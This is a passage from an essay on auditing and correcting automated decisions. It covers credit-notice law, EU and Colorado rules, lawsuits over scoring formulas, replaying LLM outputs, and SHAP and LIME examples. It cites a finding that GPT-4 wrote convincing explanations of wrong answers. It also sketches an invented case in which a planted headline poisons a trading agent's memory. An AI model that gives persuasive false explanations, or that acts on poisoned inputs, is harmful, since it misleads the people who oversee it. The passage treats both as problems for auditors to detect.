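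A more practical reason for a double standard is that engineers can repair machines, and they need technical explanations to repair technical faults. Suppose an automated car brakes hard on an empty road. The passenger may be satisfied with an explanation in terms of beliefs, such as "It took a shadow for a pedestrian", but the engineer needs to know whether the camera, the training data or the code that combines the sensor data caused the error. Machines also lack the right to privacy that protects people from intrusive examination, although their owners may have trade secrets.

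The reasons people give also tend to influence what they do next. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has reason not to hire someone equally inexperienced the following week, because her colleagues would accuse her of inconsistency. In follow-up experiments on choice blindness, people who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when asked again, so their explanations, though false when given, became a fair guide to their later behaviour.

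An explanation of a model's output normally has no such influence. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and those parameters determine the decision the next applicant gets. Someone who trusts a machine's explanation as they would a colleague's may therefore expect later decisions to be consistent with it, although nothing ensures that they will be. The operator can test for this consistency by running similar cases through the model, which is harder to do with a recruiter.

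Experiments by the marketing scholar Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest why people ask more of machines than of other people. Participants thought they understood how other people made decisions better than they understood how algorithms did, although both processes were hidden from them. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this partly to projection, in which people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person makes it in much the same way. People project less readily onto algorithms.

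These results support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that people overrate human transparency. They do not show that the standard for machines is too high, because the standard for people may be too low. For routine explanation, applying the same standard to both matters less than the practical difference between them. A program, unlike a doctor, can explain every decision without handling fewer cases, so people only need to spend time reading the explanations.

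### Explanations for applicants and explanations for repair

*The Case Against Explainability* argues that, for the people affected, machine explanations do not serve the purposes that reasons serve in law. It identifies four such purposes: to make the decision better and fairer, to help people challenge it, to respect them as autonomous, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

Having to give reasons may make an official more careful, but a model calculates the same output whether or not anyone will explain it. Applicants may be unable to use an explanation to challenge a decision, because common methods produce charts of input weights that lay people struggle to read. Even an expert gets only a clue about the cause and has to investigate further. The paper also casts doubt on whether a machine can express respect for anyone's autonomy.

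Finally, machine explanations may strengthen authority too much. The paper cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and a 2023 finding that the language model GPT-4 could write convincing explanations of wrong answers. It also cites a survey of hundreds of papers on explanation, which found that research on making explanations persuasive had grown sharply while research on transparency had levelled off or declined. An applicant who receives a convincing explanation of a wrong refusal may be less likely to contest it. In the illustration, if the share of wrong decisions that people contest fell from 2 to 1 per cent, it would take 200 errors instead of 100 to find the fault through on-demand explanation.

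Most of this concerns explanations for the public. The paper observes that engineers developed these methods to find and fix problems in their own systems, and still use them mainly for that. A clue is useful to a reader who can follow it up. Routine explanation can improve later decisions because a person finds the fault and changes the model, which doesn't require the model to "think harder". So the paper is a good argument against relying on applicants to monitor a system, but a weak one against having engineers read explanations. It acknowledges that it offers no alternative.

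Others think a justification is enough. Górski would accept one instead of an account of a model's inner workings, and Zerilli and colleagues hold that an action needs justifying only at the level of practical reasons. This policy has advantages, since courts know how to assess a legal argument, applicants can dispute it, and it reveals no trade secrets. A lender that has to justify every refusal will discover an error when it cannot justify one, even if it knows nothing about the model.

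But a lender that can justify a refusal may still have a faulty model. Suppose the Finnish company had defended its refusal by saying that it had no evidence of the applicant's income. That might have justified caution, but the model would still have penalized applicants for their gender and language. A law could require both a justification for the applicant and a faithful explanation for the people responsible for the system and anyone who inspects it.

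### Statistics and formal guarantees

Operators can also look for faults without explaining individual decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss outcome statistics, which measure how well a system performs overall. For example, an automatic landing system might have fewer incidents than human pilots, or hospitals that use a diagnostic tool might have fewer deaths. A lender can compare approval rates for men and women whose finances are alike. Machines suit this approach for the same reason they suit routine explanation: they treat the same inputs the same way, so their faults repeat and show up in the totals.

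Statistical tests work best when a fault's errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose a lender normally gets 3 per cent of its decisions wrong, and a new fault raises that to 4 per cent. If the additional errors are spread evenly, a conventional test needs about 5,300 decisions with known outcomes from before the change, and as many from after it, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they all fall on a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants, about half of that group's decisions will be wrong, and a few dozen cases are enough. But this works only if someone has thought to compare that group with the rest and has recorded who belongs to it.

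A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. More generally, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that using statistics requires a measurable definition of a good outcome and a willingness to let some bad outcomes happen first. An applicant also cannot learn from statistics whether his own refusal was wrong. Explanation is more useful where nobody can fully specify the goal in advance or where the inputs may be wrong.

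Where people can specify everything in advance, they can sometimes do without explanations. Users trust encryption because mathematicians have proved properties of it, not because anyone explains each message. Designers can build a vote-counting system that provably follows the agreed procedure, and a lottery can be demonstrably fair even though nobody can explain why a particular number came up. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call such theoretical guarantees a form of perfect accountability, but most real decisions are too loosely defined for them.

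A lender could prove limited claims, for example that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score when everything else stays the same. It could not prove that it ought to grant a particular loan, because no formula defines which loans it ought to grant. A proof that gender is not among the model's inputs would also be of little use if the model could infer gender from the other inputs.

### Graded review in Utah

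Another alternative is for people to check a new system's decisions closely at first and less closely as evidence accumulates, much as hospitals supervise newly qualified doctors. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

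According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. It uses facial photographs and structured clinical data to choose among pre-approved treatments. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases before the pilot.

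In the first stage, covering 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, covering up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company's description, reports that two physicians check each case in the first stage, second-stage reviews take place at least weekly, and the third-stage sample is 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. Physicians will also examine every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a doctor.

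ABC News reports that to move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

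These reviews assess the system's decisions rather than its explanations. A physician judges whether the prescription suits the patient, and the published targets do not depend on why the system chose it. The reviews therefore avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations. In the first stage, they also protect patients in a way that reading an explanation afterwards would not, because a physician can stop a wrong prescription before anyone uses it.

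The illustration's arithmetic applies here too. Suppose a fault makes 1 per cent of prescriptions wrong, each patient gets one prescription, and a reviewer recognises a wrong one half the time. The chance that no reviewer notices a wrong prescription among the first 100 patients is about 61 per cent. Over the 500 reviews in the second stage, it falls to about 8 per cent. In the third stage, when only one in ten prescriptions is reviewed, a new fault would on average produce 20 wrong prescriptions before a reviewer noticed one, unless side effects drew attention to it sooner. The agreement target might not expose the fault either, since it allows disagreement on 5 per cent of prescriptions and the fault affects only 1 per cent.

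The consumer group Public Citizen criticised this kind of design before the acne pilot began, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy May 13 2026* (2026). The group warned that several pilots start with physician review and then move towards independent action by the AI, so that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is fair if the system or its patients change after the close review ends. An operator could answer it by returning to the first stage after every significant change to the software.

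An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. Utah made that comparison in early data from a separate pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The state's analysis of each disagreement suggested that the risks were generally mild, and the changes to the pilot included removing one drug from its list.

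When a physician disagrees with a prescription, the cause could be a poor photograph, a wrong answer on the questionnaire, a misreading by the model or a bad rule about which treatment to choose. Each cause needs a different fix, so a disagreement is a good time to compute and read an explanation. With 500 patients and 95 per cent agreement, explaining only the disagreements would mean reading at most 25 explanations instead of 500.

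## What legally required explanations have corrected

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so credit offers the longest record of what happens when explanations of scored decisions become routine. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Congress hoped that lenders would be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It also hoped that applicants would learn how to improve their credit standing, and that some would discover the lender had relied on wrong information and be able to correct it.

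### From a refusal to a corrected record

The last of those hopes depends on a second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the credit bureaus that collect people's borrowing histories. Together the two laws create a path from a score to a corrected record:

1. **The lender gives reasons.** It normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must state the principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to write that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.
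2. **The lender discloses the credit score.** If it used a score based on a credit report, it must give the number and up to four key factors that lowered it, and name the bureau. These factors do not replace the reasons in the first step, because the lender may have refused the loan over something else.
3. **The applicant reads the report.** The bureau has to provide a free copy to anyone who asks within 60 days of the notice.
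4. **The applicant disputes an entry.** The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, which mostly means asking the company that supplied the information to check it.
5. **The bureau corrects the record.** It must change or delete anything that turns out to be wrong or that nobody can verify. The applicant can ask it to send the corrected report to companies that recently received the old one.

The path ends there. The lender does not have to reconsider, so the applicant usually has to apply again.

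Suppose a notice gives late credit card payments as a reason. The applicant orders her report and finds that the card belongs to another woman with the same name. She disputes the entry, the bureau deletes it and her score goes up. If the late payments were hers but the scoring formula gave them far too much weight, the report would contain no error to dispute, and neither statute gives her a way to challenge the weight.

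The best measurement of how often this process changes anything comes from a December 2012 report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. FTC researchers recruited 1,001 people who broadly resembled the population with credit reports. Each participant reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with a trained helper, for a total of 2,968 reports. Participants who found an error that might affect their score disputed it, and the researchers then obtained new reports and scores.

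| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed as a result | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit risk category | 52 | 5% |

Nearly four in five people who filed a dispute got at least one change. Only a quarter of those changes moved the person into a better risk category, where a lender might have offered a loan or a lower interest rate. Even so, 5 per cent is a large share for a system that covers most American adults.

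The FTC's figures are probably a generous estimate of what refusal notices achieve. The researchers recruited people whom a lender had not recently refused, sat down with them and helped them identify errors. Someone who receives a notice in the post has to look for errors alone, and many people presumably don't. The results also depend on what people chose to dispute, and few would report an error that raised their score. A change to a credit report doesn't prove that there was an error, since a bureau must delete an entry that the supplier fails to verify.

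In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Thirty-seven of them now accepted that the information was correct. The other 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to drop their disputes.

More recent figures are higher but less reliable. In 2024 the non-profit Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their credit reports. Of the more than 4,000 who did, 44 per cent reported at least one error, and 27 per cent reported one that could affect their finances. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody checked whether the bureaus agreed that these were errors. Errors still seem to be common, but these figures are not enough to conclude that reports have become less accurate since 2012.

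The FTC study dealt only with the data. It compared scores before and after a correction and took the scoring formula as given. The disputes corrected errors but did not necessarily remove the faults that caused them. In the example of the two women with the same name, the fault might be a rule that matches accounts to people on too little information. The bureau can separate the two women's files without changing that rule, and then it will continue to mix up other people's files.

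### When a lender cannot explain its own model

A lender must give the reasons that actually led to its decision, so if the real reason is not on its standard form, it cannot tick the closest one instead.

It is difficult for a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal when the score comes from a model that nobody there understands. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB took the view that a lender could not lawfully use a model to refuse credit if it could not give specific and accurate reasons for the refusal. If a lender used separate software to estimate which factors had mattered, the bureau expected the lender to be able to check that the estimates were accurate.

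The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, remained in force, and the circular had mostly quoted from them. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but they can no longer rely on the circular for the bureau's view of complex models. Colorado's legislators still treated the federal credit notice as binding when they passed a law on automated decisions a year later, and they let lenders add to that notice instead of sending a second one.

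The duty to give reasons may well have changed models before lenders used them. A lender that has to name its reasons has an incentive to leave out variables that would embarrass it, which was part of what Congress intended. But lenders make these decisions internally and leave little public record of them, so it is hard to tell how many faults the duty has prevented, or how often lenders only got better at wording their notices.

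### What European law adds

European data protection law gives people more ways to contest an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision to enter into a contract, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. The regulation also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to have inaccurate data corrected.

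A lender could try to avoid these duties by buying its scores from another company. The lender could then argue that it had not calculated the score, and the scoring company could argue that it had not refused the loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

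The Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract had a dispute of this kind with Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that assessed her. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that the firm had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. She then asked another court to enforce the ruling, but that court did not know exactly what the firm had to disclose, so it referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Like the American rule, this requires a faithful account.

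The court also dealt with trade secrets. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Member states cannot make it a rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access. This arrangement is useful for finding faults because someone independent sees the material even if the customer never does. But the authority looks at the material to settle one person's right to see it, and may have neither the time nor the expertise to test the model.

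The Court of Justice of the European Union does not decide such disputes itself, so its judgment settled what the firm had to explain and left the rest to the Austrian court. The customer therefore won a better explanation, but the judgment did not settle whether that explanation would lead to a different score or change how the firm scored other people.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. One would clarify that a company may automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. Another would let companies refuse a request for access to personal data if the person making it abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The second change could matter for correction, depending on how courts interpret it, because people often request their data to gather evidence for another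 dispute.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits, but not those used in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

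Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But a person has to request the explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. Article 86 gives a right only to an explanation, so a person who wants the decision changed has to rely on some other law.

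The date from which people can use it is now less certain. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

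Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems, so on a literal reading, postponing those requirements need not postpone the right to an explanation. But the right exists only for decisions based on high-risk systems, and it would be odd to enforce it while the rest of the high-risk rules are suspended. If an applicant relies on Article 86 before December 2027, the lender will probably dispute that it applies yet.

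### Colorado's notice, correction and review

Colorado has tried to connect explanations to remedies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect, creates new duties for decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Many insurers and health care providers are largely exempt. The law applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final choice.

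An organisation that refuses someone on this basis, or offers them materially worse terms, must send them a notice within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to find out more, including the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used.

The person can then ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected. They can also ask for a review by a human with the authority to overturn the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, look at the primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output, and may not simply defer to the system.

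The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected tenant could correct a record of an eviction that never happened, but could not demand that a risk score of 82 be changed to 60. Human review partly makes up for this, because a reviewer can disregard an absurd score and approve the tenant even when the data are accurate.

Overturning a decision corrects it but leaves the model as it was. The act requires a company that sells a system to tell its customers about important updates and known limitations, but it does not require customers to report overturned decisions to the seller. A hundred landlords could each overrule the same faulty score without anyone discovering that they had done so for the same reason. The act also requires organisations to keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied, such as version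 numbers and logs of changes. It does not clearly require a landlord to keep the exact inputs and a working copy of the model, both of which are needed to replay the decision.

#### How much the notice must explain

The statute requires a description of the system's role but does not expressly require the reasons for the decision. The attorney general must settle such details by rule before the law takes effect. In August the Colorado Department of Law (2026) filed draft rules that would require organisations to state the principal reasons specifically. An employer that rejected an applicant because it inferred her social class from her employment history and address would have to tell her so and identify the data behind the inference. An organisation that could not accurately explain why the system had influenced its decision would be breaking the law. This is close to the position the CFPB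 withdrew fifteen months earlier, but it extends well beyond credit.

The draft includes sample notices. In one, a private school tells a pupil that it rejected him because of his grades and inferences about his future performance drawn from his social media accounts. The Colorado Department of Law adds that its examples do not imply that the information is appropriate or lawful to use. A notice can therefore explain a decision well even when the decision cannot be justified. Whether the notice helped correct the system would depend on what the pupil's parents or the attorney general did with it.

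The department published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to much of it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He says the draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if a person looked at its output and then reached the same result. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may agree with an accurate system for independent reasons.

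He is right about the logic. But people know their own reasons imperfectly, and an employer has an interest in claiming that it would have reached the same conclusion anyway. A presumption puts the burden on the party with the evidence, much as American courts do once a complainant has produced some sign of discrimination. Crenshaw says an organisation can rebut the presumption, for example, by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

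Another dispute concerns what people may see when they ask for their data. The October draft would count a system's final score or ranking as personal data that an organisation must disclose on request. Crenshaw would limit disclosure to the categories of data used to produce the score, and warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. That is a real concern for fraud detection, but it could also help people find faults, since an outsider who collects enough scores can test whether a model treats similar people alike.

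The chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy organisation EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

#### Enforcement and the challenge in court

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. People cannot sue over a missing or useless notice, although they can still sue for discrimination under other laws. An organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take it to court. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's hours. With so little money, enforcement will probably depend on complaints, and the people best placed to complain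 are those who already suspect that something went wrong.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI had sued to block Colorado's earlier law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that in April 2026 a magistrate judge paused enforcement of that law while the state considered replacing it. Under the order, xAI was expected to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of new rules or legislation (HR Dive, 2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that the challenge could also delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the new law's starting date.

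California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, which makes them much narrower than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan explains that where the rules apply, people can find out how the system processed their information to produce its output. A business must generally also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

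### Lawsuits over hidden formulas

Some Americans have learned much more about a formula by suing the public body that used it. In about 2011, Idaho reduced the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using a computer formula to set the new amounts. When recipients asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret and refused to tell them. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*), and the court made the state disclose the formula.

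The plaintiffs' experts could then examine both the formula and the records behind it. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because they were incomplete or contained obvious mistakes, and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the recipients' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. The case covered about 4,000 people, most of whom had never complained.

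A recipient could not have discovered this fault from her own notice, however well the state had written it. If the notice had listed her score on each item in the assessment, she could have checked those scores, but the fault was in how the state had derived the weights from thousands of other people's records.

In 2016, a formula replaced nurses in deciding how many hours of home care disabled people in Arkansas would get. Many lost hours, and the nurses who assessed them could not explain why. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. Colin Lecher's 2018 article in *The Verge*, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

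According to Lecher, the litigation revealed several problems. The assessment included a great many questions, but only about 60 factors affected the hours, so a small change in one of them could make a large difference. The company that turned the formula into software had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Software engineers can correct a coding mistake quickly, but the choice of factors is up to the programme's designers.

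The coding mistakes emerged in court, but a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the formula in 2018 because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The state replaced the formula with a different assessment system the following year. If the agency had followed the right procedure, it might have kept the formula, with or without corrections.

The Houston teachers' case is often cited with the other two, but it revealed less about the formula involved. The school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The district used low ratings as a reason to dismiss teachers. SAS kept its calculations secret, and even the expert the teachers' union hired, who got limited access under a confidentiality order, could not reproduce the scores.

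In 2017 a federal judge allowed the union's due process claim to go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The judge rejected the union's other main claims, including the argument that using the scores at all was irrational. The district settled that October, and the public never found out whether the formula was faulty. Under the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

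The case showed why a formula can be hard to correct even when everyone agrees that one input is wrong. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores too. In a system that rates people relative to each other, correcting an error for one person sometimes requires recalculating everyone's result.

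Courts do not always require disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a criminal sentence partly informed by a commercial risk score called COMPAS, even though the company that made it would not reveal how it weighted the inputs. The court required only that judges receive written warnings about the score's limitations. It reasoned partly that the defendant could check the answers and public records that went into the score, which let him correct his data but not examine the formula.

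### Who gets corrected, the person or the formula

In these examples, routine notices mostly led to corrections to one person's data, while successful lawsuits mostly ended or restricted the use of a formula. The evidence for this is uneven, because the FTC counted corrected credit reports in a sample of about a thousand people, but the lawsuits are a handful of well-known cases. Lawyers and journalists write about the formulas that courts struck down, and much less about cases that failed or were settled quietly, or about people who never found a lawyer. Nobody has counted how many scoring formulas companies changed because of something they noticed while preparing notices.

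There are still good reasons to expect this pattern. The person who receives a notice knows a great deal about her own payment history but nothing about other applicants. The law gives her a procedure for disputing facts, but seldom one for disputing the weight each fact receives. A court, by contrast, can order an agency to hand over its formula and training records, and both sides can pay experts to examine them. In a class action, where some people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, the court can also grant a remedy to people who never suspected an error.

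A right to correct data can do little when the fault is in the formula, as the Finnish loan applicant's case shows. The scoring service's data about him was accurate, so he needed an authority that could prohibit the rule.

The two routes also depend on each other. People in Idaho and Arkansas sued because they had received official notice of a cut, and the failure to explain the cut was part of their complaint. Better notices might have settled some individual cases sooner and shown the lawyers more clearly where to look. But notices with sensible-sounding explanations might also have reassured people who had good reason to sue.

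Lawsuits are slow, however. The Idaho plaintiffs waited about four years for the ruling that the formula was unconstitutional, though the court protected some of their budgets in the meantime. Striking down a formula also doesn't repair it. Arkansas had to introduce a new system with its own potential faults, and Houston could satisfy the settlement by no longer using the scores to dismiss teachers.

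An organisation that sends thousands of notices already has much of the information that the plaintiffs' experts struggled to obtain. It could count how often applicants dispute each factor, how often they turn out to be right and how often a human reviewer overturns the result, and then investigate any factor that stands out. Neither the American credit statutes nor Colorado's act requires this. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on how many cases he has brought and how many organisations he has given time to comply, but the report does not have to include the number of corrected records, overturned decisions or repaired models.

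## How an explanation is computed and tested against the system

An organisation that counts disputes may learn that something is wrong with one factor, such as late payments. To find out how that factor affected a particular decision, it has to rerun the decision with the factor changed, which it can do only if it kept everything the rerun requires.

### What a replay needs

For a simple scoring formula, the basic record of inputs, version, pass mark and any human intervention is enough. If the system uses random numbers, the operator also has to store the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates the others.

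The rules around a model also change, so a past decision can be rerun in two ways. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes re-execution, which puts the old inputs through the current system, from historical replay, which applies the policy that governed the original request. A lender can use re-execution to check whether it would still refuse last year's applicant, but it needs historical replay to explain the original refusal.

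Language models are much harder to replay. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually pick each token partly at random. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt can give different answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the computer handles together). Across these combinations, one model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by thousands of tokens.

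The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, but on another configuration it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

The user often has no control over the order of the arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers usually process a request in a batch with other people's requests, and that the batch size can change how the computer does the arithmetic. A decision could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

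Engineers can reduce this variation. Yuan and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than the usual 16-bit arithmetic, almost eliminated it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that gives identical outputs whatever the batch. It also warns that a provider may replace a model without changing its name, after which no setting will reproduce the old decision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the exact model version, software, hardware and settings. These records do not guarantee an identical replay, which may also require a log of the batches, the state of the random number generator and a copy of the whole software environment.

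An operator who cannot replay a decision exactly can still rerun it many times. If the system refuses an applicant in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 10 of 100 without her postcode, the postcode clearly matters, though nobody can be certain how the original run would have gone without it.

AI agents need a longer record because they carry out tasks in many steps. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, list ten kinds of evidence about a trading agent's decisions, including time-stamped inputs, the agent's memory and human approvals. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The studies most often recorded the agent's own account of its reasons, and least often a rerun on identical inputs.

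An invented example shows why the test has to cover an agent's memory. On Day 1, an altered headline reaches the agent's news feed, and the agent stores the conclusion that a company's prospects are good. It buys shares on Day 3 and again on Day 5. If an investigator reran the Day 5 purchase without the headline but with the stored conclusion, the agent might well buy the shares again, and the headline would seem to have had no effect. The operator therefore has to be able to restore the agent's memory and edit it as well as the inputs.

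### A separate system for explanations

Once a decision can be rerun, an operator can explain it without examining the model's internals. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed treating the explanation system as separate from the decision system. The decision system takes an input x and produces a prediction ŷ. The explanation system supplies a rule simple enough for a person to follow, which takes the same x and produces its own prediction ỹ. The explanation is faithful for that case if ỹ and ŷ match, and still match when someone changes x slightly, for example by changing only the applicant's race.

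A regulator can therefore measure faithfulness by counting how often the two predictions agree, and can find the cases where they don't. But the result depends on which changes the tester tries. If a certain postcode and a certain ethnic group always occur together in the test cases, a rule based on postcode and a rule based on ethnicity will agree every time. The tester has to vary postcode and ethnicity separately to tell the rules apart.

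### One refusal, explained three ways

A small invented formula shows how the main methods work and how they can point to different faults. A lender calculates

risk = 10 + 20L + 10I + 10LP

where L is 1 if the applicant has a late payment, I is 1 if the applicant has a low income, and P is 1 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode. Otherwise each is 0. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 30. One applicant has a late payment, an adequate income and a flagged postcode, so her risk is 10 + 20 + 0 + 10 = 40, and the lender refuses her. The engineer investigating the refusal can run the formula but cannot see it.

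#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. The best-known software for applying them to models is SHAP. It starts from a baseline, which is a case to compare the applicant with, and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values. Each input gets the average change it causes over all the orders in which one could switch them. As a formula, the share of input i is

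φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S and i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's.

Take as the baseline someone with no flags, whose risk is 10. Income is the same in both cases, so it gets nothing. That leaves two orders:

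- With late payment switched first, the risk rises from 10 to 30, and the postcode then takes it to 40. Late payment adds 20 and the postcode adds 10.
- With the postcode switched first, the risk stays at 10, and the late payment then takes it to 40. The postcode adds nothing and late payment adds 30.

The averages are 25 points for late payment and 5 for the postcode, which add up to the 30-point difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

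#### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the real one around a single case. The software makes altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them all, and fits the simple model to the results. LIME, a method from 2016, chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

where f is the real model, z is an altered copy, and w(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant.

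If the software weights all eight combinations of the three flags equally, the best straight-line fit is 7.5 + 25L + 10I + 5P. This surrogate matches the lender's decision in seven of the eight cases. They differ on an applicant whose only flag is a late payment. The surrogate gives a risk of 32.5, which means refusal, while the real formula gives exactly 30, which means approval. This applicant differs from the applicant the lender refused only in postcode, so the surrogate fails the 2017 test on the most important comparison.

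A narrower neighbourhood works better here. When the surrogate is fitted only to the applicant and the three cases that differ from her in one flag, it becomes 30L + 10I + 10P and matches all eight decisions. The postcode's weight has doubled, although neither the lender's formula nor the applicant has changed.

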